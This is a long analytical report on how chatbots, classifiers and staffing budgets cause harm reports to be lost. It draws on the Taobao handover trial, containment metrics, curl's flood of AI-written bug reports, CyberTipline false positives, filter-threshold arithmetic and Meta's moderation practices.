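The best evidence on what happens after a bot hands a chat to a human comes from Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests. They took over when necessary and dealt with all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled everything without the system. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the system started. About 6% were standard requests that the AI could handle.

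The AI system cut the average length of those standard chats by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. A finer, hour-by-hour analysis found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points, so the system may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

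Wang and colleagues then grouped the AI's chats by how the AI's part ended, and matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| How the AI's part ended | Chats | Length | Customers returning within a week | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request beyond the AI | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
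| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of length directly as percentages, which gives 19%, 41%, 10% and −65%. The table converts them.)

A worker could take over with no measurable loss of quality when the AI had reached its limits, but takeovers went badly when the customer was already upset. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did much better than those whom the software called to an angry customer, and they tended to arrive earlier in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters most, and that workers put in less effort once a chat seems beyond repair.

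The comparison doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. Alibaba randomised workers but not types of takeover, so the researchers matched customers on what was visible at the start of a chat, such as the topic and the tone of the first message. Customers who became angry were therefore compared with customers who started out similar, many of whom never became angry. Some of the difference would exist even if the late rescue had been perfect. Workers may also have stepped in where they thought they could help.

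The evidence of reduced effort is weaker than the paper implies. When workers took over an upset customer's chat from the AI, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical takeover, and took about a second longer to reply. They also took the initiative less often (in 44% of chats, compared with 58%), which is clearer evidence of reduced effort, although a language model did the scoring. Their smaller share of the whole conversation is weak evidence because they joined it later. Pay may have affected effort in all the takeovers, since the company paid a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle but appears to have paid for the AI's chats by volume alone.

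The chats that nobody took over are the most worrying for a channel that receives reports of harm. They lasted about half as long and received ratings almost as bad as those from the angry customers. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's manner, since these customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but customers who had given up would not have returned either. Only about one chat in six received a rating, so most dissatisfied customers would have left no sign of it.

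An operator can act on the results without knowing what caused them. Letting staff watch live chats and step in adds little expense if they are already on duty, and an unnecessary early takeover wastes a few minutes. For reports of harm, the bot should hand the chat to staff as soon as it detects the topic, without waiting for the person to get angry.

### Containment and resolution

Companies often judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of chats that end without escalation to staff. Suppose that in 10,000 chats, a bot solves the problem in 5,000 and escalates 1,500, and the person abandons the other 3,500. The containment rate is 85%, although the bot solved the problem in only 50% of chats. If 2% of the people who left were reporting harm, 70 reports were lost. The chat logs may still exist, but no system has recorded them as reports, and nobody has a reason to open them.

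A containment target becomes a barrier to reporting when a manager has to raise the containment rate. Suppose the manager makes the button for reaching a person less visible, and 500 of the 1,500 people who would have escalated now give up. Containment rises to 90%, but the bot solves no more problems than before. At the same 2% rate, 10 more reports of harm are lost, and probably more, since people who look for a person are likely to have more serious problems than people who abandon the chat. This can happen without anyone wanting fewer reports of harm, because the manager sees only that the containment rate has improved.

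A change in incentives at a US bank's call centre prompted *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023), a study in which participants played service agents who could either keep trying or transfer the customer. When a transfer carried a financial penalty, they transferred even less often than the penalty warranted. They showed no such bias in response to how busy the desk was. The team that sets a chatbot's limits may also have a bonus at stake.

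Billing can have the same effect. Some vendors charge for each resolution, so they have to decide whether to count customers who leave without saying if their problem was solved. As of 2025, Intercom's published definition for its support bot, Fin, counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left after the bot's last answer without asking for more help. In the invented example, a vendor that charged $1 per resolution and counted everyone who left would bill $8,500, while one that counted only solved problems would bill $5,000. The broader definition has some justification, because satisfied people often leave without saying so. But the buyer then also pays for customers who gave up, and a total for "resolutions" doesn't show how many did. A buyer can ask for separate figures for confirmed and assumed resolutions, and should have someone read a sample of the assumed ones.

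### When a low escalation rate is a good sign

Microsoft ran a randomised trial in 2023 that used escalation as its main measure of quality. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* compared an older bot, which led users through menus, with one built on OpenAI's GPT models, which answered questions in plain language from the same documents. Users of the old bot escalated in 99 of 578 engaged sessions (17.1%), and users of the new one in 66 of 835 (7.9%). The trial randomised sessions rather than users, so some people appeared in both groups. The gap was wider when the researchers counted only each user's first session during one month, at 20.4% against 6.3%.

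The trial didn't measure whether anyone's problem was solved, and it counted a user who gave up on the bot as a success. Even so, the result is probably a real improvement, because the users were Microsoft's own developers, who had trouble with logins and access. A developer who can't get into a system usually can't work, so she has a strong reason to keep trying until someone fixes the problem. Both groups could also escalate to the same engineers, who set aside ten minutes for each case.

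A low escalation rate is sound evidence roughly when the way to reach a person is obvious and equally easy with both bots, and when people whose problems remain come back or appear elsewhere in the records. Reports of harm often meet neither condition. The daughter loses nothing of her own if she stops typing, and her mother may not know that her daughter had started a report. When escalation falls in a channel like that, staff should check on the people who left, ideally by contacting a sample of them. If contact might put someone in danger, staff can read the transcripts instead.

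### Why tiresome tiers can pay

The barriers described so far come from cost-cutting and badly chosen targets. Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu showed in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019) that a company can also profit from the hassle itself. In their model, first-level agents can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which is slow and irritating. She knows how much she has lost but the company doesn't, and she escalates only if she expects the extra compensation to be worth the hassle.

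An invented example shows how this saves money. Of 100 customers, 80 have lost £40 and 20 have lost £200. The first level offers each customer £20, and a manager raises that to the full loss for anyone who escalates. Each customer considers the trouble of escalating equivalent to losing £30. Those who lost £40 would gain only £20 more by escalating, so they accept the first offer. Those who lost £200 would gain £180 more, so they escalate. The company pays £5,600 instead of the £7,200 needed to compensate everyone fully. The hassle also discourages false claims, which is the more respectable reason for imposing it. A chatbot suits the first level well because it may have no authority to pay anything and can repeat itself at no cost.

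The model assumes that customers weigh money against effort and that escalating is about equally hard for all of them. Under those assumptions, hassle sorts people by how much they have lost. Neither assumption holds for reports of harm. The daughter isn't asking for money, so persistence earns her nothing, and escalating is much harder for some people than for others. Suppose one of the customers who lost £200 was ill or struggled with written English, and escalating was as bad for her as losing £190. She would stop at £20 as well. The channel would then select for stamina, which has little to do with how badly someone has been hurt.

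Dukes and Zhu show that a company can have a motive to make complaining a hassle, but this isn't evidence that any particular company acts on it. One way to test a company's motive is to propose a cheap fix, such as a visible button for reporting fraud. A company that is merely short of money should welcome the fix, while one that profits from the hassle has a reason to refuse it.

### What consumers report

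Consumer groups have collected a good deal of evidence that people dislike these systems, but much weaker evidence of how many reports are lost. On 22 September 2026 Citizens Advice, a UK charity, published *Behind digital walls*, about people shut out of essential services. Eastern Eye, drawing on a Guardian story, gave figures that probably come from the report. Almost half of those who had to use a chatbot found it unhelpful. Among people who tried to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser, 49% reported stress or frustration, 44% had delays in solving the problem, and 14% gave up.

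The 14% is the closest figure in these surveys to a rate of abandonment. But the press account gives no sample sizes, and the figure describes people who had already had trouble reaching someone, so it can't be applied to chatbot users in general. It also covers ordinary problems with banks, energy and broadband. Citizens Advice accepts that chatbots have a role but wants providers to guarantee a "right to talk to a human", which the law in some places already partly grants.

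The Better Business Bureau (BBB), which collects complaints about companies in North America, counted 22,351 complaints mentioning AI or automation in 2023, 25,372 in 2024 and 33,809 in 2025, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*. That is a 51% rise in two years. Over 90% of nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023 were negative. Both figures sound worse than they are, partly because people go to the BBB when they are unhappy. There is also no comparable percentage for reviews that don't mention AI. The number of complaints would rise even if the bots were getting better, because more companies are using AI and more customers know the word. It may also include complaints about AI products unrelated to customer service.

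The CFPB's 2023 report on US bank chatbots relies on complaints about an earlier generation of bots. It is still a useful record of how rule-based systems fail, but it can't show how often current ones do. A Gartner survey of 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026, reported by Graham Turner, found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot to sort out a service problem. They also expected the option of a human agent. Like the experiments by Kagan and colleagues, the survey suggests that people object less to asking a machine for help than to having to go through one to reach staff.

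### What chatbots do well

A chatbot answers immediately at any hour, which is often all anyone needs for a routine question. The trial at Microsoft suggests that language models give considerably better answers than menus, and the models in that trial are now three years old. Automation can also save time when it works. In Citizens Advice's own example of correcting an energy bill, submitting a meter reading online can take less than an hour, while someone without reliable digital access may wait as long as six weeks.

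Bots can also help people who never talk to them. On Taobao, the workers who supervised the AI gave slightly better service in the chats it couldn't handle, which made up 94% of all chats. Their ratings in those chats rose by 0.09 and the chats were about 2% shorter, apparently because the workers switched away to other conversations less often. Across all chats, the average length fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or in how many customers came back.

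A company can make these savings without hiding its staff. Kagan and colleagues estimated that showing customers the average wait and being open about the bot's limits could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy service, because more people would choose the bot. An operator could spend part of the savings on the cases the bot should never try to solve. On a Saturday evening, a bot that recognised the daughter's message could give her the number of a staffed fraud line, ask for her mother's name and address instead of the account number she doesn't know, and pass the whole conversation to the person on call.

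## When filtering is justified and where to set the threshold

A channel with too few staff leaves some reports unread even if it has no filter. Staff read reports in order of arrival until they run out of time, so a warning of serious harm is no more likely to be read than a complaint about a late parcel. A filter is justified when it makes serious reports more likely to be read than they would be without it.

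The need for a filter grows with the number of duplicate or false reports. A thousand people may report the same viral video. Some reports are hoaxes, and organised groups sometimes report an opponent's account in bulk, hoping the platform will suspend it. People also use language models to write false reports within seconds, which can then take hours to disprove.

A false accusation can also hurt the person it names if the organisation acts without checking. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a high-school student whose Instagram account Meta disabled after accusing her of sexually exploiting a minor. Her mother said she had posted only artwork and pictures of friends, and neither of them could reach a person at Meta. The users blame Meta's software, but a malicious report could cause the same harm.

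### Invented bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet. Its developers put the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and online services, so a security flaw in it could expose a great many people to attack. A report of such a flaw is a warning of harm, though the people in danger will probably never hear of it.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, describes in *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog how the quality of the project's vulnerability reports declined. From April 2019 the project paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities. It confirmed 87 and paid out over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed reports produced with language models, often called "AI slop", and people who exaggerated trivial findings.

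At the time, curl was getting only three or four reports a week. But as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the security team had seven members, several of them usually had to look at each report, and an assessment could take hours or days. At a confirmed rate of 5%, they would assess 20 reports, nearly six weeks' worth, for each real vulnerability. Slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe a fake report that included a faulty function that didn't exist, a crash that never happened, and an invented debugging session. Such reports were typically polite and confident.

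Stenberg tried milder measures first, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying the bounty at the end of January 2026.

Ending the bounty removed one reason for sending junk, but it wasn't a filter, because people still read every report. Its effect is hard to judge. Far fewer reports arrived in February, but curl had also moved from HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to GitHub, and it moved back in March. HackerOne's figures also showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, so money can't fully explain the rise at curl.

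Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months.

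A filter that rejected machine-sounding text would have saved the team a great deal of work in 2025, but a year later it would have rejected almost every report of a real vulnerability. A more accurate filter wouldn't do much about the current load either, which reached about ten reports a day at one point in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Most of these reports describe something real, even if it's only a minor bug, and someone has to work out which ones describe vulnerabilities.

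### Tips about child abuse

The CyberTipline is the US channel for reports of online child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs it and helps the police identify the most urgent cases. The law requires social media companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but no law specifies what they must do to detect it, according to América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes*. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Nearly 11 million came from Meta, according to The Washington Times (2026).

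In early 2026, New Mexico took Meta to trial over its handling of child exploitation. An abuse investigator testified that Meta's use of AI to flag abuse material was inundating investigators with false claims, according to CBS News, which cited other outlets. The claim didn't include a rate of false reports. The Washington Times reported that Meta often gave investigators too little information for a lead, and that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports. Those percentages don't measure how many tips were false, because a true report can also lead nowhere. Meta told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned its reporting, that its high numbers reflected its investment in detection and that it had put resources into keeping its reports useful.

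Amazon scanned billions of pieces of public content before training AI models on them. According to its published figures, in 2025 it sent the CyberTipline 1,098,047 reports of images and videos that its software had flagged. Staff checked the reports only after they were sent. Amazon says 4,376 were real and that it withdrew the other 99.6% as false positives. NCMEC said the reports contained no actionable information. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed material and says it has improved its detection.

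The police had trouble with poor tips before these cases. Ortutay and O'Brien (2024), in *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*, described a Stanford study that found many company reports lacked detail, so officers couldn't tell which to pursue first.

If nobody at the company has looked at the file, the police may also need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. When a company's employee has already opened a file, an officer can generally look at it without a warrant, because the officer learns nothing that the private search hadn't revealed. When only software has flagged the file, the officer may see more than anyone at the company saw, and a court may treat that as a new search.

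The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court took this view in United States v. Wilson (2021). Google had reported four email attachments because they matched known abuse images, but no employee had opened them before an officer viewed them without a warrant. Other courts have disagreed, including the Sixth Circuit, which accepted a reliable match with a known image as sufficient in United States v. Miller (2020). An AI system's guess about a new image is presumably a weaker basis than a match, because perhaps no one has ever looked at that image and judged it illegal. If a company reviewer briefly looks at the image first, an officer may therefore not need to apply for a warrant.

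At curl and at the CyberTipline, senders left the work of checking reports to the recipients. A filter may therefore work best on the sender's side, with a person reading what it flags.

### What a filter loses

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reports a month, and 2,000 of them (2%) concern serious harm. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so it passes 1,900 of the serious reports and 19,600 of the others to staff. Staff receive 21,500 reports in total, and the filter closes the remaining 78,500, including 100 serious ones.

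The channel lost one serious report in twenty, even though only 0.13% of the closed reports were misses. Like overall accuracy in the bank example, the 0.13% figure looks good mainly because serious reports are rare.

Now suppose that staff can read only 10,000 reports a month. The platform has to raise the threshold until only 10,000 pass. If that stricter filter keeps 80% of the serious reports, staff see 1,600 and the channel loses 400. This is a heavy loss, but staff would miss more serious reports under either alternative. If they read 10,000 reports in order of arrival, they would find about 200 serious ones without a filter and about 880 among the 21,500 that pass the original threshold.

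### The threshold rule

Reading a report costs the same whether or not it turns out to be serious. Closing it costs nothing unless it is serious. Let p be the probability that a report is serious, M the cost of missing a serious report, and R the cost of a review. The expected cost of closing the report is p × M, so the platform should send it to a person when

p × M > R, or equivalently p > R ÷ M

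If reviewing a report costs $4 and missing a serious one costs $10,000, the cut-off is 4 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04%. Staff should read any report with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being serious.

By this rule, many thresholds that sound cautious are far too high. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the daughter's message. If the bank's scores are true probabilities and a review costs $4, that threshold makes sense only when missing a case of financial abuse costs less than $6.

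The platform's filter also closes too many reports, even at 95% sensitivity. The average closed report has a 0.13% chance of being serious, about three times the cut-off. Reading all 78,500 closed reports would cost $314,000 and find 100 serious ones, which are worth $1 million on these assumptions. Reading only those above the 0.04% cut-off would be cheaper still, if the filter can tell them apart.

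A classifier's raw score often isn't a probability. A score of 0.001 can be treated as one when setting the threshold only if about one in 1,000 reports with that score is serious. Checking this requires reading many low-scoring reports. If one in 2,500 of them is serious, a batch of 10,000 would contain about four serious reports, too few for a precise estimate.

M also has to be the harm that a review could prevent, which may be less than the harm reported. If reviewers overlook half of the serious reports or reach them too late, M halves and the cut-off doubles to 0.08%. About 0.4% of the reports in Amazon's batch were real, ten times the 0.04% cut-off, but a police officer could have done little to prevent harm after reading one that contained no actionable information.

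A single threshold for the whole channel is a mistake because the cost of missing a report varies by type of harm. If missing a report of a threat to someone's life costs $1 million, the cut-off falls to one in 250,000, and staff should in practice read every report that might contain such a threat. Missing a report of a misleading product description might cost $50, in which case a cut-off of 8% would be adequate.

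Every threshold implies a weight for a missed case of abuse, whether or not anyone states it. Some people will object to assigning such a weight, but stating it at least lets others challenge it.

### When the staff budget sets the threshold

The rule applies only if the platform can buy as much reading time as it wants. With a fixed number of staff, the best it can do is rank reports by p × M and read from the top until time runs out. The number of staff then sets the cut-off, and the harm from a miss affects only the order in which reports are read.

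The same example shows what that budget implies:

| Reports read | Serious reports found | Serious reports lost | Cost of reading | Cost of each additional serious report found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 400 | $40,000 | $25 |
| 21,500 | 1,900 | 100 | $86,000 | $153 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0 | $400,000 | $3,140 |

Increasing reviews from 10,000 to 21,500 costs another $46,000 a month and finds 300 more serious reports, at about $153 each. A platform that could pay for this but doesn't is acting as if missing a serious report costs less than $153, even if its managers would put the cost at $10,000. If a miss does cost $10,000, reading every report would be better than stopping at either of the lower levels.

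But a small budget doesn't prove indifference. Trained reviewers can be scarce, and hiring takes months. Reviewers may also miss more when nearly everything they read is harmless, and the table doesn't account for this. curl's security team couldn't simply buy more hours. Stenberg asked the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he didn't expect much to change. A large company has more choice, so it is fair to ask its managers how much it would have cost to find the next serious report they decided not to look for.

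### Why the filter doesn't learn from its mistakes

A filter improves by training on reports with known outcomes. In the example with 95% sensitivity, staff establish the outcomes of 21,500 reports a month. The outcomes of the 78,500 closed reports remain unknown, so staff can't tell which 100 are serious. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which the decision being evaluated also determines which cases get checked. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they can see whether a person offends on release only if they release that person.

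If the platform's team tests the filter only on reports that staff have read, all 1,900 serious reports in the test will be ones the filter passed, so the filter will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

Retraining can make this worse. If the team labels closed reports as harmless, 100 serious reports enter the training data with the wrong label. If several of them resemble the daughter's message, the next version will be more likely to close messages about carers who steal. Training only on reports that staff have read avoids the wrong labels, but the filter then learns nothing about the kinds of harm it never lets through.

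Some wrongly closed reports come to light because the sender writes again, appeals or goes to an ombudsman, but these are probably a small and unrepresentative share. Westpac, for instance, received very few complaints about its lost hardship forms. To estimate how many other reports were wrongly closed, staff have to read a random sample of what the filter closes.

Those outcomes also show when the reports have changed. People at curl read every report, so they could see in spring 2026 that machine-written ones had become worth reading. A filter that had been closing machine-written reports since 2025 would have produced no evidence that it should stop.

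The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 serious reports are in a language the filter has rarely seen, and it catches 57% of those and 97% of the other 1,900. It misses 43 reports in that language and 57 of the others. Overall sensitivity is still 95%, but the reports in that language are 5% of the serious reports and 43% of the misses.

Filters also have few past examples of unusual harms or badly written reports to learn from. A frightened person may leave out the main fact or put it in the last line, and someone writing in a second language may use a phrase that no earlier report contained. Selective labels keep these reports scarce in the training data, because few get far enough for anyone to label them. A filter could easily learn to score fluent writing higher, which would have favoured the polished fake reports sent to curl.

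The platform can send reports to a human reviewer whenever the filter was trained on few reports in the same language or on the same subject. If the rare language accounts for 5,000 reports a month, reading all of them would cost at most $20,000 and save 43 serious reports, or at most about $465 for each one saved.

### Alternatives to closing a report

Merging duplicates saves reading time and loses little if the reports are about the same thing. NCMEC now bundles reports of the same viral content. The number of CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and NCMEC gave bundling as one reason, according to Fight the New Drug, a US campaign group. NCMEC also attributes part of the fall to the spread of encrypted messaging. Software can avoid losing a second victim's details by attaching the later report to the earlier one and showing the reviewer what is new.

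Asking for more of the right detail can shorten each review. In *Being 'Targeted' about Content Moderation*, Lewington (2021) compared three kinds of report on a gaming or video service. He used illustrative figures, assuming that a report about a user takes 30 minutes to investigate, one about a whole video takes 12 minutes, and one about a marked section takes one minute. For 1,000 reports, that makes 500, 200 and 17 hours. He also recommends including a little of the material around the marked section, which raises the review time to a minute and a half, because an insult can look different after the message that provoked it.

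If the $4 review in the invented example takes 12 minutes, cutting it to a minute and a half would lower its cost to 50 cents. The staff who could read 10,000 reports could then read 80,000. Few channels could expect such a gain, but the example suggests that improving the form may keep more of the serious reports from being missed than improving the classifier would.

Extra fields reduce the number of reports, so it's better if software collects the evidence. Lewington gives the example of the PlayStation 5, which lets a player attach up to 40 seconds of recorded voice chat to a harassment report. Longer reports aren't necessarily more useful. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and he would like a short first paragraph written by a human. If an essential fact is missing, staff can ask for it while the report stays open.

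In principle, delay gives staff time without rejecting anyone. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that even emergencies would have to wait until August unless the person reporting them had a paid support contract. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the maintainers came back rested and Stenberg knew of no major incident, though he said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

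The backlog Stenberg feared didn't arrive. Curl received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity, according to his weekly email of 8 August 2026. The project had been getting more than one report a day in May, so one might have expected 30 or more to build up during the month's closure. Other security teams he belonged to had seen little slowdown over the summer, so some of the missing reports may have been lost rather than postponed. Delay is also much riskier when the harm is already happening. In the daughter's case, her mother would lose another £300 each time the carer went to the cash machine.

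Rate limits restrict how much one person can send. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, and Stenberg has said he would welcome similar limits on vulnerability reports, or a minimum account age. A limit works against one person with one account but does little against people who open new ones. It can also block the most useful senders. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single automated email, received on 5 November 2026, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. curl had asked for it, and it came from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. A stalking victim with 50 threatening messages to report would hit a limit too. Charging a fee would deter more junk, but Stenberg rejected this partly because it would also deter some people with real findings.

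Reporter reputation systems use a person's record to set how soon their next report is read. This suits security research, where the same people report repeatedly, although HackerOne's reputation system didn't protect curl from the flood. Many people who report abuse or fraud will do so only once and have no record. When a filter closes a true report, it may also make the person who sent it look like someone who sends false ones. It is safer to use a good record to move a report up the queue than to use a bad or missing record to close it.

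curl's latest measure is to share the reading. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept the private channel for high and critical ones. Over 90% of reports in recent years have fallen below "high", according to Stenberg in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). He accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. An organisation can't publish reports of abuse in this way, but it can send the less urgent ones to a larger, less specialised team. The curl team also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports. They decided against it because the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, and if curl refused to list a real flaw, someone else would.

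## How platforms rank and close user reports

A social media company uses software to rank what needs review, its staff work down from the top, and it closes some reports that nobody has read. It can't ask the public to help assess threats or intimate images, as the curl project could with its less serious reports. Meta's process is the best documented, because the company has published an outline of its method and a former employee leaked thousands of pages of internal documents.

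### How Meta decides what staff read first

On a page it last updated in November 2024, Meta lists three factors that determine which content its reviewers see first:

- severity, or how likely the content is to lead to harm online or offline
- virality, or how quickly people are sharing it
- the likelihood that it breaks Meta's rules

Meta's reviewers handle both posts that users reported and posts that its software picked out. Meta gives the same three ranking factors for both and mentions no separate ranking for user reports, so the two apparently compete for the same reviewers. Some reports never reach a reviewer, because if the software can analyse the reported content, it will "automatically take action—or not".

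Meta justifies this method by saying that reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that people had reported. According to Meta, too much of that content was mild or clearly within the rules, which left too little time for the most dangerous content, and many of the reviewers' decisions were of little use for training the software.

Meta's method resembles ranking reports by p × M, where p is the probability that a report is serious and M is the harm from missing it. For p, Meta uses the likelihood that content breaks a rule, which isn't the same as the probability that someone is in danger. Severity and virality together serve as M. Virality is included because removing a post quickly spares everyone who would have seen it later.

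Meta doesn't say how it combines the three factors, and the method can greatly affect how reports rank. In an invented example, a woman reports a private message from her former partner: "I know which days you're at your sister's." She is the only person who will see it. Someone else reports a rude joke about football fans that two million people will see. One simple method multiplies severity, audience and likelihood. Another replaces audience with 1 + log₁₀(viewers) before multiplying, so an audience ten times as large adds only 1 to that figure.

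| | Private threat | Rude joke |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (points) | 100 | 1 |
| Viewers | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Likelihood of breaking the rules | 90% | 30% |
| Score with the full audience | 90 | 600,000 |
| Score with the logarithm | 90 | 2.2 |

The joke ranks far above the threat under the first method and far below it under the second, provided the software detects the threat. The 90% estimate is generous, because the message is alarming only to someone who knows that the man isn't supposed to know where she goes. If the software assessed the message without that context and gave it a 2% chance of breaking the rules, the message's score would fall to 2, and the joke would rank above it even with the logarithm.

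Meta says it gives priority to severe content that could cause harm offline, so it may well have guarded against this. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the weights. Someone building a similar system could rank content aimed at one person separately, ignore the size of its audience, and reserve some staff time for it. The software should also use what the reporter wrote, since only the woman knows why the message frightens her and she can explain it in a sentence.

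### The cost memo of 2019

On 6 August 2019, a Facebook employee wrote an internal memo titled "Cost control: a hate speech exploration". It became public in 2021, among documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* quotes the memo as calling hate speech "clearly the most expensive problem" in moderation, because it required reviewers around the world who spoke the local language.

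The memo gives shares of spending but no dollar amounts. Reactive work, in which staff respond to a problem after it arises, took 74.9% of the money, and proactive work took 25.1%. Enforcing the hate speech rules took about 81% of the reactive spending, and appeals were next at about 11%. English was the most expensive market, at about 38% of hate speech spending.

The author listed three ways to spend less: review fewer user reports, fewer posts that software had detected, and fewer appeals. More specific options included ignoring hate speech complaints that seemed "benign" and "adding friction to the appeals process". The author ended by asking how much the company could cut before it lost the ability to review user reports and to search for hate speech on its own.

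Reviewers took action on at most 25% of user reports, which made the reports an obvious target, according to Newslaundry, an Indian news site that drew on The Indian Express. But 25% is a high rate for a reporting channel, and curl's team read every report even when fewer than 5% were real. If a review costs $4 and a report has a 25% chance of being valid, skipping it makes sense only if missing a valid report costs less than $16.

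The proposal is to skip the reports least likely to be valid, which would miss fewer valid reports than skipping at random. But software then has to judge which reports are benign before anyone has read them.

The company denied that it had made budget cuts or that the memo called for them. A spokesperson said that its teams spent more hours on hate speech every year, and that the document considered ways of working more efficiently. The denial is hard to reconcile with the memo author's statement that "cost reductions are coming no matter what we do", although a prediction in a memo doesn't prove that cuts followed. The Indian Express asked how much the company spent each year on reviewing hate speech and didn't get an answer.

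### Less time for users' complaints

Facebook did change how it handled user reports that year. Citing internal documents, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful in public statistics. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries the opening of the Journal's article. The spokesperson's statement could still be true, because total hours spent on hate speech can rise while the hours spent on user reports fall.

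The documents also include estimates of how much the software could do in place of reviewers. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure for hate speech at 3–5% and estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. When the software's confidence level was too low to delete a post, Facebook showed the post to fewer people but didn't punish the account.

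These were rough internal estimates, and the software may have flagged many more posts for review than it removed. Today's language models are also much better than the classifiers of 2019. But the estimates weaken Meta's argument for that period, because moving reviewers away from user reports works well if the software finds most of the harm by itself, and Facebook's engineers thought it was far from doing that.

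### Closed because of "high volume"

In March 2020, early in the pandemic, Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and would rely more on software to sort user reports. Some reports would get no human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* describes the notice users received, which mentioned a high volume of reports and included the words "we weren't able to review your report this time".

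Facebook was still sending this notice in June 2023 for reports that its software rated as lower risk. Meta told Axios that its criteria included how likely the content was to pose a serious threat and how many people were likely to see it. The company declined to say how many reports received no human review.

After three years, the notice is hard to explain by a temporary rush. The sender at least learns from it that nobody looked at her report, so she has a reason to try another route. A notice that the post "doesn't break our rules" would discourage her more, even if only software had checked the post.

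The Axios reporter had posted about a difficult time for transgender people, and several weeks later the post attracted anti-transgender memes and comments. She reported those that seemed to break the rules. Facebook removed none of them. It found some acceptable and closed other reports because of high volume. After she contacted Meta's press office, the company removed all but three, including at least one that it had told her it wasn't reviewing.

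A handful of comments is too few to estimate an error rate, and the company had an obvious reason to take a journalist's complaint seriously. Still, most of the comments did break the rules when someone reviewed them properly. The reporter pointed out that she had a way around the filter that most users lack. GLAAD, a US group that campaigns for LGBTQ people, called the closures "gravely concerning".

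### Language models take over reviews

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies these systems as tools built on large language models. Meta said it would switch only once the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

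Meta published encouraging early results. The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. One system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. Those figures aren't directly comparable, since 80 languages might already cover most people online.

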